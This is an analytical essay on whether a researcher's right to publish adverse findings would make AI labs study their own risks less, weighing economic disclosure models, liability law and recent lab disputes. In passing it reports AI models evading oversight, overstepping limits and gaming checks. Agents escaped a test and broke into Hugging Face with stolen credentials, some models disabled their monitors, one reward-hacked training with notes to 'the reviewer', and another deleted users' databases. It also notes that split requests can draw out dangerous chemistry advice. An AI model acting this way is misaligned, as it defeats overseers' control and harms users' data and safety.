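# Would guaranteed publication rights discourage AI labs from studying their own risks?

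## What a right to publish would mean inside an AI company

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employ researchers who study how those systems fail and what harm they could do. Sometimes this work produces an adverse finding, a research result that a company's product or conduct is more dangerous than its public statements suggest. The company usually has discretion over whether anyone outside can read such findings.

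A publication right is an enforceable guarantee that a researcher may publish findings on a company's risks without its consent, or choose not to publish them. The argument for it is that the people who know most about the risks work for firms that stand to lose money when the risks become known. The objection is that a company would react before there was anything to publish, by commissioning fewer studies, writing less of them down, or giving the sensitive ones to people who don't hold the right. If the reaction were strong enough, the public could end up knowing less than it does when companies decide what to publish. No large AI lab appears to have granted its staff such a right, so the prediction is untested there, and most of the evidence has to come from other industries.

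### Who decides now

An employment contract normally gives the company ownership of what a researcher produces at work, and a confidentiality clause forbids sharing it without permission. The company then reviews each paper internally and decides what to release.

Some employment terms still apply after people leave. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The practice became public only in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and took the details to Kelsey Piper of Vox. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) described clauses that kept some DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year after they left. Noncompete clauses make it harder to resign in protest, though they don't restrict publishing itself.

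DeepMind's review also became stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that would help competitors or show that Gemini, Google's main AI model, was weaker than its rivals. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also described DeepMind holding back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a wish to hide Google's own failings doesn't explain. DeepMind said it remained committed to research while balancing its strategic interests.

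These reports are mostly about commercial advantage. A paper showing that Gemini lags a rival is embarrassing, but it isn't an adverse finding, because lagging a rival endangers nobody. The approval process is still relevant, since a safety researcher presumably has to go through it too. Later news from DeepMind concerns what the lab studies more directly than what it allows to be published. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a Financial Times report of July 2026 that Google was overhauling the lab's research strategy and had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

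At OpenAI the dispute was over economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing its economic research team's negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which is based on the WIRED report, says at least two employees quit over the conflict. One was the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2024) noted that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until he left that year, was not the first person there to have trouble over research he wanted to publish. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

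The evidence since then is mixed. In the spring of 2026 Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist OpenAI hired in 2024, had killed or sidelined several studies on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap and the urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT steers career decisions, and the long-run economy. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on that article, points out that the claim about killed studies rests on anonymous sources. Lehane, speaking on the record, didn't deny that some research had lost priority and described the choice as a preference for "applied physics, not theoretical physics". In August 2026, however, OpenAI published findings that it had no obvious commercial reason to release, since it sells AI to businesses. According to Fortune (2026), its report showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, and included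 a graph of enterprise usage that went flat at the end of 2025.

Other labs use their discretion to publish unfavorable results. Saunders notes that Anthropic has published research on users who regretted decisions they had delegated to its model Claude, and experiments in which junior engineers using its coding tool worked barely faster and understood the work less. Saunders adds that Anthropic builds its brand partly by publishing bad results.

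If the allegations about Lehane are accurate, they suggest that a lab can drop awkward studies even when its researchers have no right to publish. Critics of a publication right therefore need to estimate how many more studies a lab would drop under one, rather than compare that lab with one that investigates everything.

### Four routes by which a finding gets out

A publication right would be a fourth way for adverse findings to reach the public, and each of the four gives a company that wants to limit its exposure a different reason to act.

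A publication right lets the researcher decide whether to publish. The company can't block a finished paper, so any control it has must come earlier, through which questions it funds, whom it assigns to them, and how much it puts in writing. It also has a reason to fix the problem the researcher found, or at least to persuade the researcher that it is doing so, because a researcher who trusts the company's response has less reason to publish. People who argue that publication rights would discourage risk research tend to leave out this incentive.

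A duty to publish obliges the company itself to make findings public, whether or not a researcher wants to, so the company gains nothing by keeping the researcher content. It will care instead about how the rule defines which results count, how much detail is enough, and whether a company that never looked has anything to report. It may also care whether the rule exists at all. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would stop US states from requiring AI developers to disclose their safety plans and tests or report incidents. By his reading, the bill would undo most of the main AI laws that California, Illinois and New York have passed. Wiblin writes as a campaigner, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law.

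A leak breaks the company's rules, and it becomes more likely as more people see the finding. That gives the company a reason to limit who sees it, monitor how staff communicate with outsiders, and punish the leakers it catches. Unlike an ordinary leak, a whistleblower report usually goes to a regulator or another body named in law, and the law may protect the person who makes it. The company still has much the same temptation to restrict access to the finding. Meta, whose internal research leaked in 2021, offers the closest look at what a company does after such a disclosure.

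Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. These can include e-mails, drafts and chat messages, even if the researchers don't want to release them and the study is unfinished. The natural response is to create fewer documents, or to run sensitive work through lawyers, because legal privilege keeps confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice out of discovery. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives AI labs a concrete reason to think about this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describing one widely reported break-in by OpenAI's systems as just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches discovery, the state can demand OpenAI's internal records of those incidents, regardless of what OpenAI's review process would have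 let its researchers publish.

Leaks and lawsuits already give a lab some reason to be careful about what it learns and writes down. A publication right would add to that pressure, but it would add less for findings that were likely to come out anyway.

### Three ways of avoiding the right

A company can study its risks less by not running a test in the first place. OpenAI has disclosed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Suppose a safety team at a company in that position proposes to run a model through several thousand tasks and count how often it disables its monitor. If the company never commissions the test, it knows of two instances but not how often the behavior occurs, and its researchers have no rate to publish.

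When a company records less, it still runs the study, but staff share the result only by word of mouth. For example, an evaluation team might find that it can get dangerous chemistry advice out of a new model by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. The team leader tells the head of safety in a meeting, but nobody writes a report or makes slides, and the test logs expire on schedule. The researchers still have the right to publish, but they can publish only what they remember, which the company can dispute and no outsider can check.

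A company could move a study to people the right doesn't cover, who would still carry it out and write it up properly. It might hire a contractor to test whether its model would sabotage the training of a successor, under terms that give the company sole control over the report. Its employees would keep their right to publish but have no study to use it on. Restrictive terms for outsiders already exist. TheZvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce, one of four outside assessors OpenAI took on in November 2026, is not allowed to share results about internal-only models with the public.

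Of the three responses, studying less is the worst for safety, because the company itself doesn't learn of the danger and so can't fix it. A company that moves the work still learns everything, and only the public is kept from the results. Recording less falls somewhere in between, because the people in the meeting know the result today but the engineers who inherit the system next year may not. Studying less is also the hardest to detect, since a test that never happened leaves little trace. The public heard of the studies that Lehane allegedly stopped only because insiders talked to a reporter.

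### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain the present rules are, even for researchers whose work includes talking to outsiders. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Associated Press, 2026). Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's main technical contact. OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*).

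The Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to a leak inquiry, in a report that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says that the investigators named that person, Ryan Greenblatt, as the suspected leaker. METR had contracted Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. He denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI dismissed the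 three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI's research leaders gave the company's account in a 9 October note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the inquiry had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described in public. They denied that raising safety concerns or speaking out had played any part, but did not explain what the breach was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

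In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak or dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. Wang's case concerned an executive's e-mail, which she could access for recruiting. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

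All three fear the effect on employees who remain. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute and was relaying accounts from unnamed people, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. OpenAI's leaders wrote that many of their researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

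Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, but they can more easily assess the disagreement about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation and ask the company to explain how employees may work with external safety organisations. A similar dispute followed the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. Even if OpenAI is right about every violation, a cautious employee reading about these cases would struggle to say what is allowed. Anthropic's instructions for its own arrangement with METR are at least easier to follow, since they direct employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories,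 including model architectures.

The case does not test a publication right, because none of the three is reported to have held one, and the quarrel is over private exchanges with outsiders, which a right limited to publishing would probably not have covered. Korbak also describes fear among employees whose company decides what they may publish, whereas the objection is about what managers would do once they lost that discretion. The suspected leak does point to a difficulty in drafting such a right, though. The fact that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning is both a finding about risk and an architectural detail that any AI company would want to keep from its competitors.

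## The case that labs would investigate less

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a law forcing sellers to disclose their test results, even unfavorable ones, would lead them to test products less before selling them. Their models are the best theoretical support for the worry that publication rights would discourage labs from studying their own risks. The models concern ordinary products rather than AI, and a duty to publish rather than a right, so they don't match this case exactly.

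### When buyers can believe a seller who claims not to know

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller will test a product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not test it if the law makes disclosure mandatory. They call this result paradoxical. It comes from what buyers conclude when a seller stays silent, not from the cost of testing, since testing is free in their model.

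In a made-up example, a product is equally likely to be worth 100, 60 or 20 to a buyer, so it is worth 60 on average. Only a test can show which value is right, and buyers can't see whether the seller has run it.

Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary and that buyers assume a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay 60. A seller can then gain by testing in secret. If the result is 100, it announces the result and charges 100. Otherwise it stays silent and still gets 60. That averages about 73, so every seller will do it, and buyers will eventually notice that silent products are the ones that tested at 60 or 20. They will then offer only 40 for a silent product, so a seller whose product tested at 60 does better by announcing it. That leaves only products worth 20 in the silent group. A seller who hasn't tested also gets 20, whereas testing would bring in 60 on average, so it tests.

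Now suppose the law makes sellers reveal any result they have, and they obey. Buyers then know that a silent seller never tested, so they pay it 60. A seller that tests and reveals the result also gets 60 on average, so it gains nothing by testing, and even a slight cost or dislike of risk will deter it. The disclosure rule makes it safe not to test, because buyers can now believe a seller that says it has no result.

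An AI lab under a well-enforced duty to publish would be in a similar position. It could say it had no evidence of its model deceiving users, and customers would have no reason to suspect a hidden study and might not ask whether the lab had studied the question at all.

### When tests cost money

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a more realistic model in which testing costs money. Each firm makes a different product and doesn't know at first how much harm that product will cause. It can pay for a study to find out, at a price that varies from firm to firm. Customers don't know the price or whether the firm paid it. A firm that knows the harm can prove it, for instance by having an independent body vouch for the test. In the first version of the model, firms aren't liable for harm, so the study matters only through its effect on what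 customers will buy.

When studies cost money, a firm may be silent because it never ran one. Customers who hear nothing therefore expect a product somewhat worse than average, rather than the worst possible one. A firm with bad news can stay silent because customers can't distinguish it from firms that never looked.

The firm's profit, before the cost of the study, is π(h) when customers expect harm h. Under mandatory disclosure, the study is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to the firm, which is its average profit over all the results it might have to reveal minus its profit when customers assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm reveals h only if it is lower than s, the harm customers expect from a silent firm. The study is then worth E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)], because the firm can withhold a result worse than s and earn π(s), as it would have without the study.

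Polinsky and Shavell prove that the study is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure. To see how large the gap can be, suppose a firm with no production costs sells 10 − p − h units at price p, where h is the harm customers expect, so its maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4. The actual harm is 2 or 6, with equal probability. The firm makes 16 if customers know the harm is 2, makes 4 if they know it is 6, and makes 9 if they assume the average of 4.

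Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that does the study makes 10 on average and a firm that doesn't makes 9, so the study is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose half of all firms have done their studies. A third of the silent firms are then hiding a harm of 6 and the rest haven't done the study, so customers expect a harm of about 4.7 and a silent firm makes about 7.1. A firm that does the study makes 16 half the time and 7.1 the other half, which averages 11.6, so the study is worth about 4.4. A firm whose study costs 3 would therefore run it only if it could keep a bad result to itself.

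Even if customers infer nothing from silence, the study in the example above is worth 3.5 under voluntary disclosure, against 1 under mandatory disclosure, and most of the gap comes from the freedom to withhold a bad result. The argument therefore doesn't depend on customers being suspicious of silence, and real customers may not be suspicious enough. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't.

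More research isn't always better for society. Polinsky and Shavell value the information in the example at 2 to society. Mandatory disclosure leads firms to skip worthwhile studies that would cost between 1 and 2. If disclosure is voluntary, firms also carry out studies costing between 2 and 4.4, which is more than the information is worth.

Under mandatory disclosure, customers also learn of every hazard that a firm has found, and they don't shun a firm that is silent only because it doesn't know its product's risks. Firms do more studies under voluntary disclosure, so customers who would otherwise have been needlessly wary get more good news. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, and they admit that they couldn't find a simple condition for when each one is.

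Critics of publication rights should be careful with this result, because it implies nearly the opposite of the claim that forced openness leaves people knowing less about danger. In this model, the extra research under voluntary disclosure reaches the public only when it is reassuring, and firms hide the worst results however many studies they run. Under mandatory disclosure firms run fewer studies, but the public sees all of them, including the findings that firms would otherwise hide.

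In the model, a firm that discovers a hazard can change its price but can't make the product safer. For an AI lab, fixing the hazard may be the main reason to run the study. If the study never happens, the danger remains, whether or not the public would have heard of it. Lost repairs are therefore a stronger argument against a publication right than lost publications.

### When the company has to pay for the harm

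Polinsky and Shavell then add liability to their model. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless. Firms take enough care to avoid paying, so the earlier results still hold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers expect compensation and stop caring about the risk, so a disclosure requirement no longer affects sales. The firm still wants to know how dangerous the product is, because it has to set a price that covers the claims.

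Liability could counter the incentive to investigate less, and debates about AI often assume that it does. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. But the incentive works only if the company pays whether or not it looked for the risk.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts do not meet this condition. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to prove that the chemical caused it. That takes scientific research, which the manufacturer is best placed to do. A manufacturer that has done no research will usually escape liability, because neither the victims nor the government is likely to do it. One that has done the research and found a danger may have supplied the evidence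 against itself. Wagner concludes that a rational manufacturer will choose not to research its products' dangers.

Wagner's main evidence is how little testing manufacturers had done. In 1984 the US National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80% of an estimated 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. That fits her theory but also fits others, and she blames the courts only in part. A cancer study cost $2–4 million in the mid-1990s, customers tended to assume that products were safe, and managers could expect to have moved on before any harm appeared. The figure shows that firms can leave risks unexamined on a vast scale, but not how much more they would have tested if nobody could have used the results against them.

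Wagner restricts the argument to latent harms, which appear late and have many possible causes. When an injury is immediate or unmistakable, victims can prove the cause without the manufacturer's help, so ignorance protects the manufacturer much less. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, had an identifiable victim and left logs for investigators to read. A slow decline in some chatbot users' mental health would be more like cancer caused by a chemical, and a lab could more easily avoid blame by never studying it.

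A company also loses the protection of ignorance once somebody else does the research. Wagner argues in a 2004 article on environmental law, summarised in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, that when the stakes are high companies will also pay to discredit public research. In *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), she argues that many corporations have delayed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the science on which it depends.

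Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found a similar problem in how companies police their own staff. Suppose the law punishes a company for its employees' crimes no matter how hard the company tried to prevent them. Internal policing then lowers the company's expected punishment by deterring some crimes, but raises it by uncovering others that the government might have missed. If the second effect is large enough, a heavier fine can lead a company to police itself less. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, later compared this rule with ones that reduce the penalty for companies that run compliance programs or report wrongdoing.

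The problem Arlen describes resembles an AI lab's more closely than the product models do, because the company is investigating itself and its investigators produce the evidence. But Arlen's company fears a prosecutor, while a lab under a publication right would also fear how readers would react to the findings.

### What changes when the researcher decides

All of these models assume that the company must reveal its results or that the state can obtain them. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes tell whether a firm has the information, since otherwise it couldn't enforce disclosure. Under a publication right, by contrast, each researcher decides whether to publish.

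That weakens the effect that Matthews and Postlewaite describe. When a lab under a publication right is silent about a danger, it may never have looked for it. Its researchers may also have found the danger and not published because the company fixed it, or because they decided a paper would help attackers. Outsiders can't tell which, so staying ignorant earns a lab less trust than it would under a strict duty to publish. A publication right still deters research in a simpler way, by making a bad result more likely to come out.

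In other respects, a publication right could worry a company more than a duty to disclose would. A company with a duty to disclose can usually write the disclosure itself and include the context and the planned fix. Under a publication right, the researcher chooses the wording and the timing, and may be on bad terms with the company by then. A manager deciding whether to approve a study has to guess how the researchers will behave a year later, and a cautious manager may assume the worst.

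In the product models, customers bear the harm themselves, so bad publicity reduces sales. But many of the dangers that AI labs study would fall on people who never bought anything from them. A business that uses an AI model to process invoices may not much care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. The lab would worry more about how regulators, courts and its own staff would respond to such a finding than about lost sales.

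### The arithmetic of a single study

A simple calculation puts these considerations together. Suppose a lab is thinking about a study that costs 1 (the unit could be a million dollars) and has a 0.3 chance of finding a hazard. Knowing about the hazard is worth B = 20 to the lab, because it can fix the problem before it causes an accident. If the finding becomes public, the lab loses L = 40 in business, legal costs and regulatory trouble. Let r be the chance that the finding becomes public. The lab's expected gain is

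0.3B − 1 − 0.3rL

When a lab can decide what to publish, a finding it withholds gets out mainly through leaks or lawsuits, so this example assumes that r, the probability of the finding getting out, is 0.1. The lab's gain from the study is then 6 − 1 − 1.2 = 3.8, and it runs the study. If a publication right raised r to 0.6, the gain would be 6 − 1 − 7.2 = −2.2, and the lab would drop the study. The lab breaks even when r is about 0.42.

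Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but r is probably fairly low when labs have discretion over publication. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online forum post, mentions current and former lab employees who say that some safety research stays unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns. The post calls this evidence limited and anecdotal, and also lists innocent reasons for not publishing, such as lack of time and the risk of helping attackers.

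Changing one input at a time shows how much the answer depends on the others.

| Case | Gain at r = 0.1 | Gain at r = 0.6 | Break-even r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 3.8 | −2.2 | 0.42 |
| Fixing the hazard is worth twice as much (B = 40) | 9.8 | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| Publicity costs half as much (L = 20) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| The hazard is less likely (0.1 instead of 0.3) | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.25 |

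The publication right stops the study in only two of the four cases. When a study costs little relative to what it might find, the break-even r is close to B/L, and the lab's decision depends mostly on whether fixing the problem would help it more than the expected publicity would hurt it.

This suggests that the studies most at risk are those of harms that fall mostly on people outside the lab. A lab badly wants to know about a flaw that would let thieves copy its most valuable model, so B is large and the lab probably still runs the study. If the lab instead suspects that its chatbot makes some lonely users lonelier, B is small because others bear most of the harm, and L is large because the lab would get the bad publicity. A modest rise in r could then be enough to stop the study. A publication right also matters most for these findings, because the company has little reason of its own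 to act on them. Liability could raise B by making the lab pay for harm it failed to prevent, but it could also raise L if the study became evidence against the lab.

The calculation favors critics of a publication right in two ways. It assumes a large jump in r, from 0.1 to 0.6. If leaks and lawsuits had already pushed r to 0.45, the lab would have dropped the study anyway, and the right would have made no difference. It also uses a study that is fairly close to the break-even point, whereas a lab choosing among a hundred studies might find that few of them are that close.

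### Looking worse by looking harder

L also depends on what other labs publish, because customers, journalists and regulators compare labs. A lab that searches harder will find more hazards, and if it can't withhold the findings, it may look more dangerous than a rival with the same hazards and a smaller safety team. Mark Zuckerberg complained of something like this comparison effect at Meta in a 2021 email, but the best measurements of it come from hospitals.

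American hospitals are commonly judged in part by how many of their surgical patients develop blood clots in their veins. Doctors often need a scan to detect these clots, and some hospitals scan far more often than others. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals and sorted the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 discharges and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The group that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots.

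Bilimoria and colleagues scored hospitals on their size, accreditations and quality programs. The top quarter recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 and the bottom quarter 4.8, even though the top quarter gave patients the recommended treatment to prevent clots slightly more often (95.5% of the time against 93.3%).

The earlier analysis used claims data, which are crude, so its risk adjustment could have missed differences between patients. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated it with clinical data and a more detailed adjustment for risk. A hospital's scanning rate was still the dominant influence on its clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate. This makes it much less likely, though still possible, that the whole pattern arises because some hospitals have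 sicker patients, who have more clots and so get more scans.

According to *The role of early venous duplex screening*, the clot measure is one of a set of indicators designed to rank surgical programs and impose financial penalties on hospitals, among other purposes. A hospital could therefore improve its ranking by scanning fewer patients. These studies show that the comparison effect can be large, but they don't establish that any hospital scanned fewer patients in response. Doctors also have strong reasons to scan a patient who might have a clot, even if doing so worsens the hospital's figures.

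The same thing could happen between AI labs. Imagine two labs whose models have the same twenty serious flaws. One has a large team that attacks its model to find flaws and finds fifteen, while the other has a small team that finds three. If both teams have a publication right and use it, anyone who counts the papers will conclude that the first lab's model is five times as dangerous. If only the first lab has granted the right, the second may appear to have no problems. A lab would therefore have good reason not to be the first to grant it.

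Readers could correct for this if they knew how hard each lab had looked. Researchers could make that correction for hospitals because insurance claims record every scan, but nobody outside an AI lab can see how many hours its staff spend searching for a given flaw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how outside assessors might work within AI companies, notes that readers can judge a report better if it discloses what access the assessors had and what limits they faced. Lab researchers who use a publication right could disclose the same information. Some audiences may already give labs credit for searching, as Anthropic seems to expect when it publishes unflattering results. But Anthropic chooses which results to publish, so its experience is a poor guide to how a lab without that choice would fare.

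### The argument in writing about AI

Nobody appears to have argued in print that publication rights would lead AI labs to study their risks less. Several writers on AI policy have made related arguments, mostly about what companies record or disclose rather than what they investigate.

The closest argument about motive is in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which says that developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress documentation of dangers, because a court may later treat the documents as evidence. This is an incentive to record less rather than to study less, and the paper uses it to argue for requiring documentation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same behavior in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to think AI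 will be immune.

Running a test can also create legal risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that a company could face penalties merely for producing certain results. If a tester prompted a model into working out nuclear secrets, for example, the company might possess information that the law forbids it to hold. A careful lawyer might well advise against running that test. A publication right would add little to this deterrent, because the company would fear prosecution rather than publicity.

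*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that show their safeguards to be weak, though it concludes that existing practices can manage most of the risks of disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly suggests that companies may be more willing to take part in outside assessments if less becomes public. It describes an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the assessment were disclosed. This is the closest anyone comes to addressing the trade-off behind the objection, but it is a judgment about what companies would accept, with no data on what they have done.

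A lab could also keep testing but choose easier tests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that governments increasingly require companies to show that their systems have passed some safety evaluations, which gives companies a reason to run them. Because a failure could hurt its reputation, a company may prefer evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper on markets in which sellers choose what information to provide, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate.

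For instance, if a safety team proposed the monitor-disabling test described earlier, its managers could approve fifty tasks instead of several thousand and set a pass as disabling the monitor no more than twice. The researchers would be free to publish the study, but they would have only a pass to report and a rough estimate of how often the model disables the monitor. An outsider who counted the lab's safety studies would see no decline.

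## The case that labs would keep investigating

A lab that stopped studying its risks would build and sell AI models without knowing how they fail, and it would have to defend that ignorance to courts, customers and its own safety researchers. Labs might keep investigating even if publication rights were guaranteed because, for most of the dangers they study, not knowing would harm them more than bad publicity would.

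### Findings a lab needs for its own products

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, as it later described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff had seen signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the assigned task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks.

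Anthropic did this months before it came under public pressure over its models' behavior. A model that learns to fake its results is a worse product, so the company would have wanted to know about the problem no matter who could publish the findings.

Other safety failures annoy customers more directly. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and whole operational databases without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that by the end of September 2026 OpenAI had cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. OpenAI could hardly have made that decision without testing the model. Good safety results also help with sales. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety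 legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an OpenAI test of computer-using models in which the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

These examples all involve dangers that a customer would notice or pay to avoid, but product research can miss other kinds. OpenAI uses AI judges to search user conversations for misbehavior, starting with those in which the user's mood gets worse. It has found that its models are roughly twice as likely to break its rules for model behavior in these conversations. But a search that starts with worsening moods could miss someone who is happily becoming dependent on a chatbot.

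The studies that Lehane allegedly stopped at OpenAI covered subjects such as AI's environmental impact and how ChatGPT steers career decisions. Few customers would cancel a subscription over findings on either subject, so a lab could test its products heavily and still drop its research on harms to society. Anyone counting its safety papers might not notice that this research had stopped.

### What the law expects a manufacturer to know

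*Borel v. Fibreboard*, a well-known asbestos case, weighs against Wagner's argument that ignorance protects manufacturers. An insulation worker developed asbestosis and mesothelioma after 33 years of exposure, and in 1973 a US federal appeals court held several manufacturers strictly liable, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973). The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. The judges rejected this and held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", according to the opinion on Justia. Each had to keep up with the science and test its own product, doing as much research as the danger warranted. The evidence suggested that none of the companies had ever tested its product's effect on the workers who installed it.

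If courts treated AI labs the same way, refusing to investigate a risk would be a poor defense. For example, a lab whose model helped someone commit fraud couldn't escape liability by proving that it had never run a routine evaluation that would have predicted the fraud.

However, the asbestos manufacturers were in a weak position partly because other people had already done the research. One expert witness testified to "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and human health from before 1935. There may be no such literature on a danger that appears only in a model nobody outside the lab can use. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the defendants wanted to show that even leading scientists couldn't have known of the danger when the companies sold the products. The California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in failure-to-warn cases, as Casebriefs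 explains. In AI, many of the leading researchers work for the companies a victim would sue. If they all avoid a question, each company can truthfully say that nobody knew the answer.

A publication right would make it harder for labs to argue in court that they didn't know about a hazard. Once researchers at one lab publish a hazard, a court can presume that every other lab knew about it, so the others gain less by not looking. As more labs grant the right, it might therefore do less to discourage them from investigating.

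Nobody disputed that Borel got asbestosis from asbestos dust. The expert standard wouldn't help a depressed chatbot user prove what caused the injury, which is the difficulty Wagner stresses.

*Borel* makes ignorance less safe for a company, but actual knowledge can still hurt it more than presumed knowledge. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose "to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on this. Still, a lawyer advising a lab would see that a single internal report may be enough to prove what the company knew, while proving what it should have known may take expert witnesses.

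### Researchers who might leave

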